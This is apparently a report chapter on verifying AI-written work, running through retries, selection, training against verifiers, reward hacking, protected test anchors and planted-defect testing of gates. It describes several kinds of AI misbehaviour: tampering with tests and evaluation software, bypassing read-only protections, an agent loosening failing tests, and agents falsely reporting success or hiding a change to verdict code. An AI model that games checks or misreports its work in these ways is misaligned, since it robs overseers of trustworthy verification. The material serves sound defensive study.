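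Replication tests whether a result depends on one analysis. Jarmak wanted to know how much code AI agents had written. Counting the changes explicitly labeled as written by agents gave a lower bound of 14.5%. An earlier, exploratory analysis had also produced a range for the total, but a replication with a plan fixed in advance couldn't estimate anything beyond the labeled changes, so Jarmak dropped the range and kept the lower bound.

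Replication is more practical now that an AI can easily repeat an analysis. But if the same model starts from the same cleaned data, it may make the same mistake. For a replication to be useful, the AI has to start from the raw data and reach its own result before reading the first analysis.

Other work can be judged only by what happens later. One developer in Huang and colleagues' survey warned that an agent's unrequested architectural decisions can cause trouble long afterward. The company could try its new cancellation policy on a random tenth of new customers for three months, then compare complaints and costs with those of the rest. Jarmak adds that later outcomes should stay linked to the original approval. Otherwise a change counts as a success because somebody merged it, even if the team withdrew it the next day. This kind of check is slow and suits only decisions the company can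 still reverse.

#### Asking the author to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now also asks authors to show that they understand their work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the experimental rules for 2027, each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

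This would shift some of the work to the authors, who would have to understand each paper well enough to present it. A limit on papers per author would also give them a reason to choose carefully.

A video can't show that a theorem is true, because an author can explain a mistaken proof clearly or a correct one poorly. An author could also read out a script written by AI, so follow-up questions would be a stronger test.

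Software teams can use the same idea at a checkpoint. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers, before showing them the answers, which parts of the system a change will affect and how to undo it. Before taking responsibility for the cancellation policy, the person who proposes it should be able to say, without asking the AI, what a customer who leaves on day 10 would receive and why.

### When people are worse than AI checkers

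One objection to all these checkpoints is that people are slower than AI checkers and sometimes less accurate. There is good evidence for this. In Chandra and colleagues' study, the physics specialists' own answer keys contained mistakes, and an AI judge caught every cheating agent in Ghosh's experiment. Jarmak also cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use automated systems. Green concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies assign to them.

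The usual reply is that people decide what the system should do and remain responsible for the result. Wang and colleagues expect this to remain true even if AI writes nearly all code, because many decisions depend on an organization's preferences or on information that only one person has. People would spend more of their effort specifying what they want and evaluating what they get.

The objection is right about questions that evidence can answer. If an AI checker finds more coding errors than people do on a sample of the team's own work, the team should use it, and having a person read the work afterward may add little except delay. Evidence can also partly settle what the contract means. An AI that has the contract may read the cancellation clause more accurately than a tired employee, and it should quote the clause when it disagrees with the employee's answer.

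The reply is right about choices. An accuracy score can't determine whether the company should be generous about the cancellation day in its next contract or release code with a known fault. When the AI and the employee disagree about the current contract, someone has to decide for the company, because the company will owe the money.

Making someone responsible for a decision doesn't make them accurate or give them control over it. Jarmak draws on Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who argue that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. If the finance team can't see the planned refunds or stop the payments, its approval only determines who gets the blame. The company then has to give the team that control or move the responsibility to whoever already has control.

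The person who owns a checkpoint must know enough to judge what they are approving. An engineer who approves the refund specification without knowing the contract knows no more about what the company intends than the AI does. Owners can also lose the knowledge that qualified them. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in 1983, where automation took over the routine work and left people with rare cases they no longer had the practice to handle. If the finance team sees only one refund question a year, its members should still work out a few ordinary refunds from the contract by hand.

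## Accounting for retries, selection and training against the same check

A person at a checkpoint usually sees only the version of the work that passed. The AI may have made 19 earlier attempts, and a pass is weaker evidence that the work is correct when the pipeline reruns the AI until a version passes.

Suppose a check accepts 5% of defective attempts, and an AI makes 20 independent attempts at a task, all of them defective. The check has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of rejecting all 20, so it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. To cut that 64% to 5%, the check could accept only about one in 390 defective attempts.

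Real attempts are rarely independent. If all 20 contain the same mistake and the check is a fixed test, they all get the same result, so trying 20 times is no riskier than trying once. For example, refund code that keeps the plan's formula fails the employee's test every time. But a generator that is given the reason for the failure can change the output for only the case that failed, for instance by returning €20 for day 10 alone, and may pass on the second attempt.

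A pipeline can also generate many candidates and keep the one that scores best, or train the model on the check's verdicts. Both practices weaken the check, but in different ways.

### Retrying until something passes

The harm from retries depends on whether the AI can solve the task at all. Suppose a company gives its AI 1,000 tasks. On 900 of them, each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct. On the other 100, the AI lacks a fact it needs and is never correct. The check accepts all correct work and 5% of defective work, and the AI retries each task until an attempt passes.

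| Attempt | Correct work accepted | Defective work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 77 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.1 | 46 |

With the same check, the share of accepted work that is defective rises from 1.2% after one attempt to 7.2% after 20. The AI soon finishes the tasks it can solve, so later attempts go almost entirely to tasks it can't.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They let models retry until their code passed a small set of tests, then tested the accepted code on a much larger set. False acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew. When the penalty for a defective program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. Some weaker models could not match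 a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

Those models are old, but the same ceiling applies to any check that sometimes accepts bad work. It doesn't apply to a sound proof checker, which rejects every invalid proof no matter how many an AI submits. The AI can therefore retry freely as long as it can't change the statement it has to prove.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

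When a pipeline keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, the winner is usually better than average, but its score is likely to be too high. If quality and scoring error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, on average half of the winner's apparent lead is error.

That is still a real improvement, but quality can fall when a few bad candidates get very high scores. If one candidate in 100 exploits a flaw that earns it the top score, picking the highest-scoring of 100 candidates selects an exploit 63% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. The SpecBench search that selected a lookup table over a real compiler failed in this way.

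*Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that developers usually grade scoring models by their average accuracy, while selection depends on the few candidates with the highest scores. The problem also arises in robot control, where *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger pools increasingly favored actions with overoptimistic scores. Choosing at random among the high-scoring actions helped only modestly. A team that selects this way should check a sample of winners against an anchor, because a sample of all candidates would contain few of the errors that get selected.

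### Training on the verdict

Retries and selection leave the generator unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempts a verifier rewards more likely on later tasks.

Suppose 60% of a model's attempts are correct and 40% are defective, and the check accepts 5% of the defective ones, which is 2% of all attempts. If training eliminated everything the check rejects and kept the rest in proportion, about 97% of attempts would be correct and 3% defective. The work would be much better, but the check would accept every remaining defect, so its false acceptance rate would have risen from 5% to 100% without any change to the check.

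Such defects get into training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 test-passing solutions from the data used to train a public coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the task described. An AI review judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong and the other differences to be harmless or unclear.

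Rewarding some wrong work doesn't always make a model worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding them for passing either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set (about 105 per task). In the main experiment, the model trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other. On held-out tasks, it scored only 0.20 points lower, and the experiment ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

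Of the suspect rewards, 48% had gone to code that was actually wrong. (The others mostly involved faults in the stricter tests or disputed conventions.) But such rewards did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Training with the weak tests seems to have left existing errors in place without introducing new ones. Zhang's result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, so it is weak evidence about longer training of stronger models.

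*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) showed clearer damage. Its models explained why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request, and a program could calculate exactly which facts had determined the decision. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so a model could score well by citing nearly everything. Training on this verifier's score brought that score to 0.940 but lowered the true score from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

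Verifiers that scored work too high did more than twice as much damage as those that scored it too low, for the same amount of error in ranking answers. A second implementation reproduced the direction of this result but not its size. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring how often a verifier prefers the worse of two answers before training on it, and erring toward strictness.

The two studies are compatible. Zhang's weak tests gave a wrong program the same reward as a right one, so they did not push the model toward the wrong one. In the access-policy experiment, padding earned a higher reward than an accurate explanation. A designer should therefore ask both how often the check is wrong and whether some easy kind of bad work scores higher than good work.

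Adding judges may not solve the problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models against an AI judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the resulting errors.

### What the Qwen team's monitor changed

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the developers of the Qwen models describe how they deal with this problem. They want a verifier to be scalable, meaning it uses few enough resources to run throughout training; faithful, meaning its verdict reflects what the user wanted; and robust, meaning its verdicts remain reliable when a stronger model tries to exploit it.

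Most verifiers meet only two of these requirements. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are scalable and faithful but easier to exploit. Expert review is faithful and robust, but no company can afford it for every attempt.

The team then looked for suspect behavior in one of its coding models, which passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts.

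| Behavior | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the fix to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

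These are all weak associations. The low pass rates for tampering don't show that it makes a model less likely to pass, because a model may tamper mostly when it can't solve the task. The team had also already blocked several of these methods. Only retrieving the solution had a much higher pass rate than average, and the tests can't detect it because the retrieved code is correct.

The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and reduces the reward for suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks and added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The team also used an AI judge to remove training tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests.

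Across three benchmarks, the average share of hacked solutions, which passed the tests but triggered the monitor, fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share of clean solutions, which passed without triggering it, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The paper's introduction attributes the improvement to the task filter and the monitor together, but the detailed results only compare training with and without the monitor, so they don't show what the filter contributed.

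The overall pass rate, counting both hacked and clean solutions, fell from about 69% to 61%. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The monitor supplied both the training signal and the measure of success. If the model learned a trick that was not on the list, the resulting solutions counted as clean. To estimate how many of the clean solutions are genuine, somebody would have to review a sample with a method not used in training.

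### When a model writes its own answer key

In self-play, a model writes tasks, works out the answers and trains on those of its solutions that match the answers. Developers often call this process grounded if the answers come from running code. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tests which errors the process can correct.

Researchers trained a small model to misread "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". The model then wrote specifications and programs, and the programs' output became the answer key. In every task the researchers audited, the key contained the misreading. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time on questions where the misreading mattered.

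When a version of the model without the misreading wrote the programs for the key, the figure rose to between 23% and 58% in four runs. One of these runs continued for six rounds and reached 88%.

Running code corrected mistakes about the programming language. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, the nearest even number, but the model usually answered 55. Answer keys produced by running the code cut this error from about 61% of answers to 4%. Running the refund program could also correct a mistake about how Python rounds cents, but it could not show that the contract counts the cancellation day as used.

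Even training against a correct key may not remove an error that appears in nearly every answer. The loop trained only on tasks that the model solved in some but not all of eight tries. A second planted error affected at least 99% of answers, so the model almost never produced a right answer to learn from. In one run with a mostly correct key, the error still appeared in 96% of answers after six rounds.

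Correcting the model's misreading of "at most" also created a new mistake. When a list didn't contain the limit, the model increasingly counted the next number above it, such as counting 17 among prices of at most 16. After three rounds, it overcounted in 18% to 38% of answers, although its old misreading gave the right answer in these cases. A test that covered only the original error would have missed this.

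The researchers tried to get the model to write tasks with such lists, but it never did in 2,061 tasks they could check. Sometimes it instead changed the specification to state that the limit doesn't count, so a correct program for that specification matched the misreading.

The study used one small model and an answer key from a version known not to have the planted error. A team rarely knows which errors another model is free of, so the safest answer key comes from a source that settles the disputed point, such as the contract.

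### Whether the check should change

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so verifiers must evolve along with generators. Advocates of fixed anchors reply that a standard cannot serve as an anchor if the pipeline can revise it. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), the software around a self-improving agent must never control its own grading, permissions or audit logs. The reason, according to *L3M* (2026), is that an agent that can change the evaluator or weaken a theorem's statement can raise its score without improving its work.

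There is good evidence that fixed tests become weaker checks as models improve. Rajan gave two models 49 programming tasks and asked them to write patches that would pass each task's tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, but the share still rose from 8.2% to 21.8% when Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the task described.

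There is also good evidence against letting an agent revise its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models repeatedly rewrite programs that play Atari games, along with their tests. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 played worse than random play.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one and told the agent only whether it had accepted the change. On the game Breakout, the audit improved the final score for all six models tested. Revealing the audit's scores never improved the average result and usually lowered it, though results varied widely between runs.

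Part of the benefit came from being able to keep the old version. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when keeping the old version depended on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 when it depended on the hidden audit. This is only modest evidence that the audit has to come from outside.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the Qwen team's argument is about whether a check should change and the case for fixed anchors is about who may change it. The two could be reconciled by letting only an owner outside the loop change the checks from one version to the next. In the refund example, the contract remains the standard, and the finance team can replace a test that no longer reflects it well.

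*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that the owner examine such a revision by scoring a fixed set of candidates with the old check, the new check and a protected reference. Here the finance team wants to add the case for day 17, while the AI proposes changing the expected refund for day 10 to €21.

| Fixed candidate | Under the contract | Current test | Finance team's revision | AI's revision |
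|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the contract | Right | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always pays for the extra day | Wrong | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Pays €20 on day 10 and for the extra day otherwise | Wrong | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The finance team's revision changes one verdict to match the contract, while the AI's revision changes all three, two of them for the worse. The comparison can therefore show whether a revision strengthens the check or changes what it checks for, provided the candidates include the relevant mistakes and the AI can't edit the reference.

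This arrangement works only if the owner examines the revisions, because an owner who relies on an AI judge's report is not really independent of the AI systems being checked. When Rajan had an AI write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix. In an earlier run without a filter for such tests, an AI judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

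Human upkeep is also slow and incomplete. Rajan reports that the maintainers of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

The reconciliation is therefore sound for release checks, which change rarely enough for someone to review each revision. It is harder to apply to a training monitor that needs new rules after every stretch of training. For such a monitor, the owner could let an AI add rules between reviews but keep a separate final check that the AI can't revise. None of these experiments compared owner-approved revisions with automatic ones, so we don't know how much is lost by waiting for approval.

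### Rules for a check under repeated use

The host should count every attempt, including those by parallel agents and those the pipeline discarded, and report the total with the verdict. The team can then use its own records to limit the number of attempts. In the example with 1,000 tasks, if a defect does twice as much harm as a correct result does good, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third isn't. A task that reaches the limit should go to a person, who should ask what information is missing before allowing more attempts.

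The team also needs a final check that it never uses for feedback, choosing among candidates or training. Guo and colleagues kept their final evaluation separate from the hidden audit for this reason. The information from accept-or-reject verdicts accumulates, so ten of them can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities.

For the refund, the finance team could draw 900 past cancellations at random, recalculate the refunds from the contract and divide them into three sealed batches of 300. If a release fails on one batch, the team tests the revised code on the next. The team still needs to count attempts, because a program that fails on 1% of cancellations has a 4.9% chance of passing any one batch but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

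The owner should also replace held-out tests once the generator has had a chance to learn their answers. A growing gap between scores on old tests and on new ones of similar difficulty suggests that it has learned them. The old tests are still useful as visible tests to catch the return of known bugs. After any retraining, the team should remeasure the false acceptance rate on the new model's work.

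## Enforcing the anchors and testing the gates with planted defects

A rule that only the finance team may change the refund test has no effect if the AI can open the file and replace €20 with €21. Keeping an anchor fixed takes five steps: giving it an owner outside the pipeline, storing it where the agents can't write, recording a fingerprint of it, having a separate party re-run the checks from a clean state, and publishing a list of what is still trusted.

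### Ownership, storage and hashes

The software has to require the owner's approval, because naming an owner in a document doesn't stop other people from making changes. GitHub, a widely used site for storing code, lets a project require a named team to approve any change to chosen files (GitHub, *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets*, 2025). Under such a rule, the finance team would have to approve changes to the refund tests, while other changes would go through ordinary review.

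A project can also refuse every upload that touches a named file or folder, as GitHub's *About rulesets* explains. A separate list exempts certain people, teams and programs from the rule. This list is part of the trusted base, since adding the agent's account to it would cancel the protection. Giving that account the right to edit the rules would have the same effect.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Replacing €20 with €21 in the test changes its hash, so the host can compare the test's current hash with the approved one before each run and stop if they differ. The check detects a change but doesn't prevent it. The agents also must not be able to write to the record of approved hashes, or an agent could change the test and then record the new hash as approved.

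### Re-running the checks from a clean state

An unchanged test can still give a false result if the agent controls the environment where the test runs. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that looks for exploitable flaws in benchmarks for AI agents. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. In the most common major flaws, the scoring ran in an environment the agent could change or relied on output the agent could influence.

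Another agent then repaired the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but a new search found others. Only four repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The repairs worked poorly where the agent and the scoring shared an environment, because no patch to the scoring code could separate the two. A result computed in an environment the agent can write to is therefore not evidence, however good the tests are.

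In Philipp's system for certifying solver answers, a separate agent rebuilds each program from scratch, confirms that the result is identical to the first agent's version, re-runs the tests, and often writes a new counterexample. This agent also found mistakes in its own gates. One comparison had passed without comparing any files because the file names were wrong.

Jarmak adds that each verdict should record the exact versions of the artifact, the verifier and the environment. Otherwise, a pass for yesterday's refund code could be used to approve today's. The verdict must also control whether the change can go ahead, since recording a rejection doesn't by itself stop the change.

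### Publishing what is still trusted

SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software from tampering on its way to users, calls for an explicit statement of how each artifact was produced. It advises against concluding that an artifact is safe because the system's settings look right, since they are hard to get right and keep right.

Philipp's *trust manifest*, a list of trusted parts that comes with each result, serves a similar purpose. Every entry needs a reason. A program compares the unproved assumptions in the code with the manifest and fails if they differ. The manifest also lists the tools that enforce the rules, so a reader can see that these are ordinary programs without proofs.

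A manifest for the refund could also give a way to test each item:

| Still trusted | Who is responsible | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The reading of the cancellation clause | Finance team | Have a second person work out several refunds from the contract |
| The protection on the tests and hashes | Platform administrator | Try to change them from an agent's account |
| The program that runs the tests | Platform administrator | Give it refund code that is known to be wrong |
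| The rule that blocks failed changes | Platform administrator | Try to merge that code |

### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

An instruction not to edit a file works only if the agent reads, understands and follows it every time. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, written instructions influence what Claude tries to do, while the surrounding software controls what Claude can do by enforcing permission rules.

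Instructions help keep models from bypassing protections. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), three models continued 100 real coding sessions in a simulated environment where a file they needed to change was read-only. With no stated rule, the models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 runs. When the project's instructions prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs.

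The high rates without a rule also show that marking a file read-only is not enough if the agent can remove the mark. The models tended to treat the error as a fault to repair. A pipeline should therefore tell agents that the block is deliberate and put the protection under an account they can't use.

Agents can also misread an instruction. For *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of project rules and scored their work with hidden tests. Three agents scored about the same with the file as without it. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the program that the tasks hadn't mentioned. In 11 of 36 steps, it passed its own tests and reported success although it had failed most of the hidden tests.

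Dhuri also put a gate between three of the agents and a mock service. The agents attempted forbidden requests in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all. Five steps are too few to show whether the file changed the agents' behavior, and because of an error in Dhuri's script, neither condition ran without the gate. The gate's success is easier to interpret, because a fixed program compared each request with a list of forbidden ones, but such a gate blocks only the requests that someone has listed.

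A permission can also cover too little. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) tested a tool for rebuilding apps with agents. The guard on locked files covered only the editing tools, so an agent could still change those files with a command. The test files had no protection, and when three tests failed, one agent loosened their limits.

Anthropic's documentation warns that rules based on the text of a command are not a security boundary and recommends a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any script or program that a command starts.

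A simple additional safeguard for tests is to copy trusted files over the agent's versions before judging the work. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program games, does this and credits the step, rather than the wording of the task, with preventing tampering.

### Planting defects in Philipp's system

A team can test its protections by planting defects and seeing which ones get through. Philipp first tried using AI agents as attackers, instructed to get past the gates by deception, but their safety training led them to refuse or stop. One agent altered the code that prints the verdict before it stopped, then reported that it had created nothing.

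Philipp then switched to a fixed catalog of planted defects. An agent wrote the defects and ran them through the real gates in an isolated copy of the system. Evidence from outside the component under attack confirmed that the defects were real. For example, a separate solver confirmed that the solution each false certificate supposedly ruled out did exist.

| What the planted defect tried to do | Planted | Accepted before the fixes | Accepted after |
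|---|---|---|---|
| Pass off a false certificate as valid | 5 | 0 | – |
| Get past the check on the translation from program to solver query | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hide an unproved assumption | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pass with a test that can't fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Print a false verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers accepted none of the five false certificates. In separate tests, two of these checkers also correctly rejected about 3,200 other inputs. Five certificates are a small sample, but the checkers' proofs cover every possible certificate, so these trials mainly confirm that the installed programs behave as proved.

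The overall total of 14 defects accepted out of 61 makes the system look better than it was. Of the 39 translation defects, 36 came from the translation check's own test suite, so it is unsurprising that the check caught them. The gates accepted 14 of the 17 defects in the last four rows, which test the rules around the checkers.

### Six gaps around the checkers

Philipp traced the failures to six gaps in the surrounding process. Three protections were incomplete, and three were missing.

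| Gap | Kind | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The guard on frozen specifications watched the editing tools but not other ways of writing to a file | Incomplete | The guard also inspects commands |
| The scan for unproved assumptions skipped some files that become part of the program | Incomplete | The scan follows every included file it can identify |
| The same scan overlooked assumptions with an unusual layout | Incomplete | The scan reads whole files instead of single lines |
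| Nothing checked whether a test could fail | Missing | A new check looks for seven kinds of empty test |
| Nothing required the translation check to run | Missing | A change to a checker can't merge without a full report for that exact version |
| Nothing fixed the code that prints the verdict | Missing | The manifest records a hash of each file that contains such code |

None of the planted defects revealed that the translation check was optional. An agent found this out by searching for every place that ran the check. The check had run only because the agents had instructions to run it, and it had never covered one of the three fast checkers.

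The code that prints verdicts had to be repaired twice. Philipp first recorded a hash of each function that prints a verdict. A reviewer from outside the project then wrote two new defects that changed only the code around those functions, and the check missed both, so the manifest now covers the whole file. For the refund, the finance team should likewise record hashes of the file that contains €20, the test settings and any helper files.

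After the fixes, the gates stopped every defect in the catalog. But Philipp wrote the fixes for these same defects, so the result doesn't show that the gates would stop new variants. The reviewer's two defects show how easily a variant can get past the gates. The fixes also match text patterns, so they may still miss unusual commands or automatically generated code.

The most serious limit is that the guards ran under the agents' own operating-system account. An agent that found an unguarded way to write to a protected file could also update the hash meant to reveal the change. Philipp leaves the remedy, a sandbox and signatures from outside the agents' account, to future work. SLSA already requires something similar at its third build level, where the steps that build a program must not have access to the key that the build platform uses to sign the record.

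This limit matters even with cooperative agents. When a guard blocked the deletion of a branch left over from the attacks, the agent running the project tried another command that the guard didn't cover. The agent was only trying to clean up, and a separate permission system stopped it.

### What mutation testing reveals

Planted defects can also test how much a specification or test suite covers. *Mutation testing* makes small changes to a working program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the checks on each altered version. If an altered version passes, either the change was harmless or the checks missed a defect.

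Philipp's agents altered verified code in 500 ways. Eight of the altered programs didn't compile, and verification rejected 396 of the other 492, or 80.5%. An agent sorted the 96 survivors, mostly by reading the code:

| What the surviving change affected | Programs |
|---|---|
| The program rejected more than it should | 32 |
| Code that reads proofs, whose output a later step checks | 25 |
| An example function with no specified result, or one too weak to exclude the change | 19 |
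| Nothing, because the program still behaved the same | 10 |
| The verdict that the program reports | 5 |
| A starting value that the specification leaves open | 5 |

Many of the survivors were harmless, so the 80.5% is not a detection rate for real defects. The survivors are more useful as a guide to what the specification leaves out. The largest group survived because the specification forbids a checker to accept false proofs but does not require it to accept valid ones. A checker with a hidden trigger for rejecting valid proofs would meet this specification. Philipp describes such a backdoor without building it, and concludes that only a review of the specification could close the gap. Similarly, a refund program that never pays anything meets the requirement that no refund exceed the price.

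The survivors that affected the verdict were a more urgent problem. The agents altered six more programs by hand to print the wrong verdict, and these also passed verification. Philipp extended the proofs to the point where the program reports its verdict, and verification then rejected all 23 such alterations.

Mutation testing also exposed weak tests for code without proofs. Of 18 deliberate changes to one program that reads solver queries, 15 passed the agents' original tests. Three of those 15 could have led the system to certify something false. The agents added 101 tests, which caught all 18.

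The finance team's own tests have this kind of weakness. The contract's formula is *p*(*n* − *d*)/*n*. Suppose a mutation divides by the price *p* instead of the number of days *n*. Both tests use a price of €30 and a period of 30 days, so the altered program still returns €20 for day 10 and €13 for day 17. A test with a price of €60 would expose the mutation, because the correct refund for day 10 would be €40 but the altered program returns €20.

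### What 40 caught defects can show

Before relying on its gates, the refund company should run an acceptance test. Someone who didn't build the gates should write 40 wrong refund programs with different mistakes, confirm that each pays a wrong amount, and submit them the way an agent would. They should also include some correct programs, since a gate that rejects everything would catch all 40. The tester should record whether each change could actually merge. Philipp twice recorded a rejected certificate as accepted because the measurement had read the wrong program's exit code.

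If the gates catch all 40 planted defects, the company can be 95% confident only that their miss rate for such defects is below about 7%, by the same calculation as for held-out tests. If they miss one, the limit rises to about 11%.

The 7% limit applies only to the kind of defect the tester sampled. If the 40 defects are instead ten wrong programs, ten altered tests, ten tests that can't fail and ten false verdicts, the limit for each kind is about 26%. After repairing a gate, the company needs new defects to test it, because catching the old ones again shows only that the repair works on them.

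Planted defects can't measure the miss rate for a kind of defect that nobody thought to plant. Suppose 90% of real defects are of familiar kinds and the gates miss 2% of those, while the other 10% are of an unforeseen kind and the gates miss 80% of them. The gates then miss about 10% of all defects, but testing with only familiar kinds would give a miss rate of 2%, however long the test ran. Random audits of accepted work can find unforeseen kinds if the auditor compares the work with the contract. Outside reviewers can also help, as they did with Philipp's verdict-printing code.

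### A checklist for the refund pipeline

1. The finance team owns the refund tests, and the software requires its approval for any change.
2. The agents' accounts can't write to the tests, the hashes, the merge rules or the list of exempt accounts. Somebody has tried each of these from an agent's account.
3. The host checks the hashes of the tests, their settings and their helper files before every run.
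4. The host runs the tests on a clean copy under its own account and sends the results directly to the gate.
5. The gate blocks the change if a test fails, crashes, goes missing or doesn't run.
6. The tests include a subscription whose price in euros differs from its length in days.
7. The trust manifest names everything a pass still depends on and who is responsible for it.
8. Somebody who didn't build the gates plants new defects before launch and after every change to the gates.
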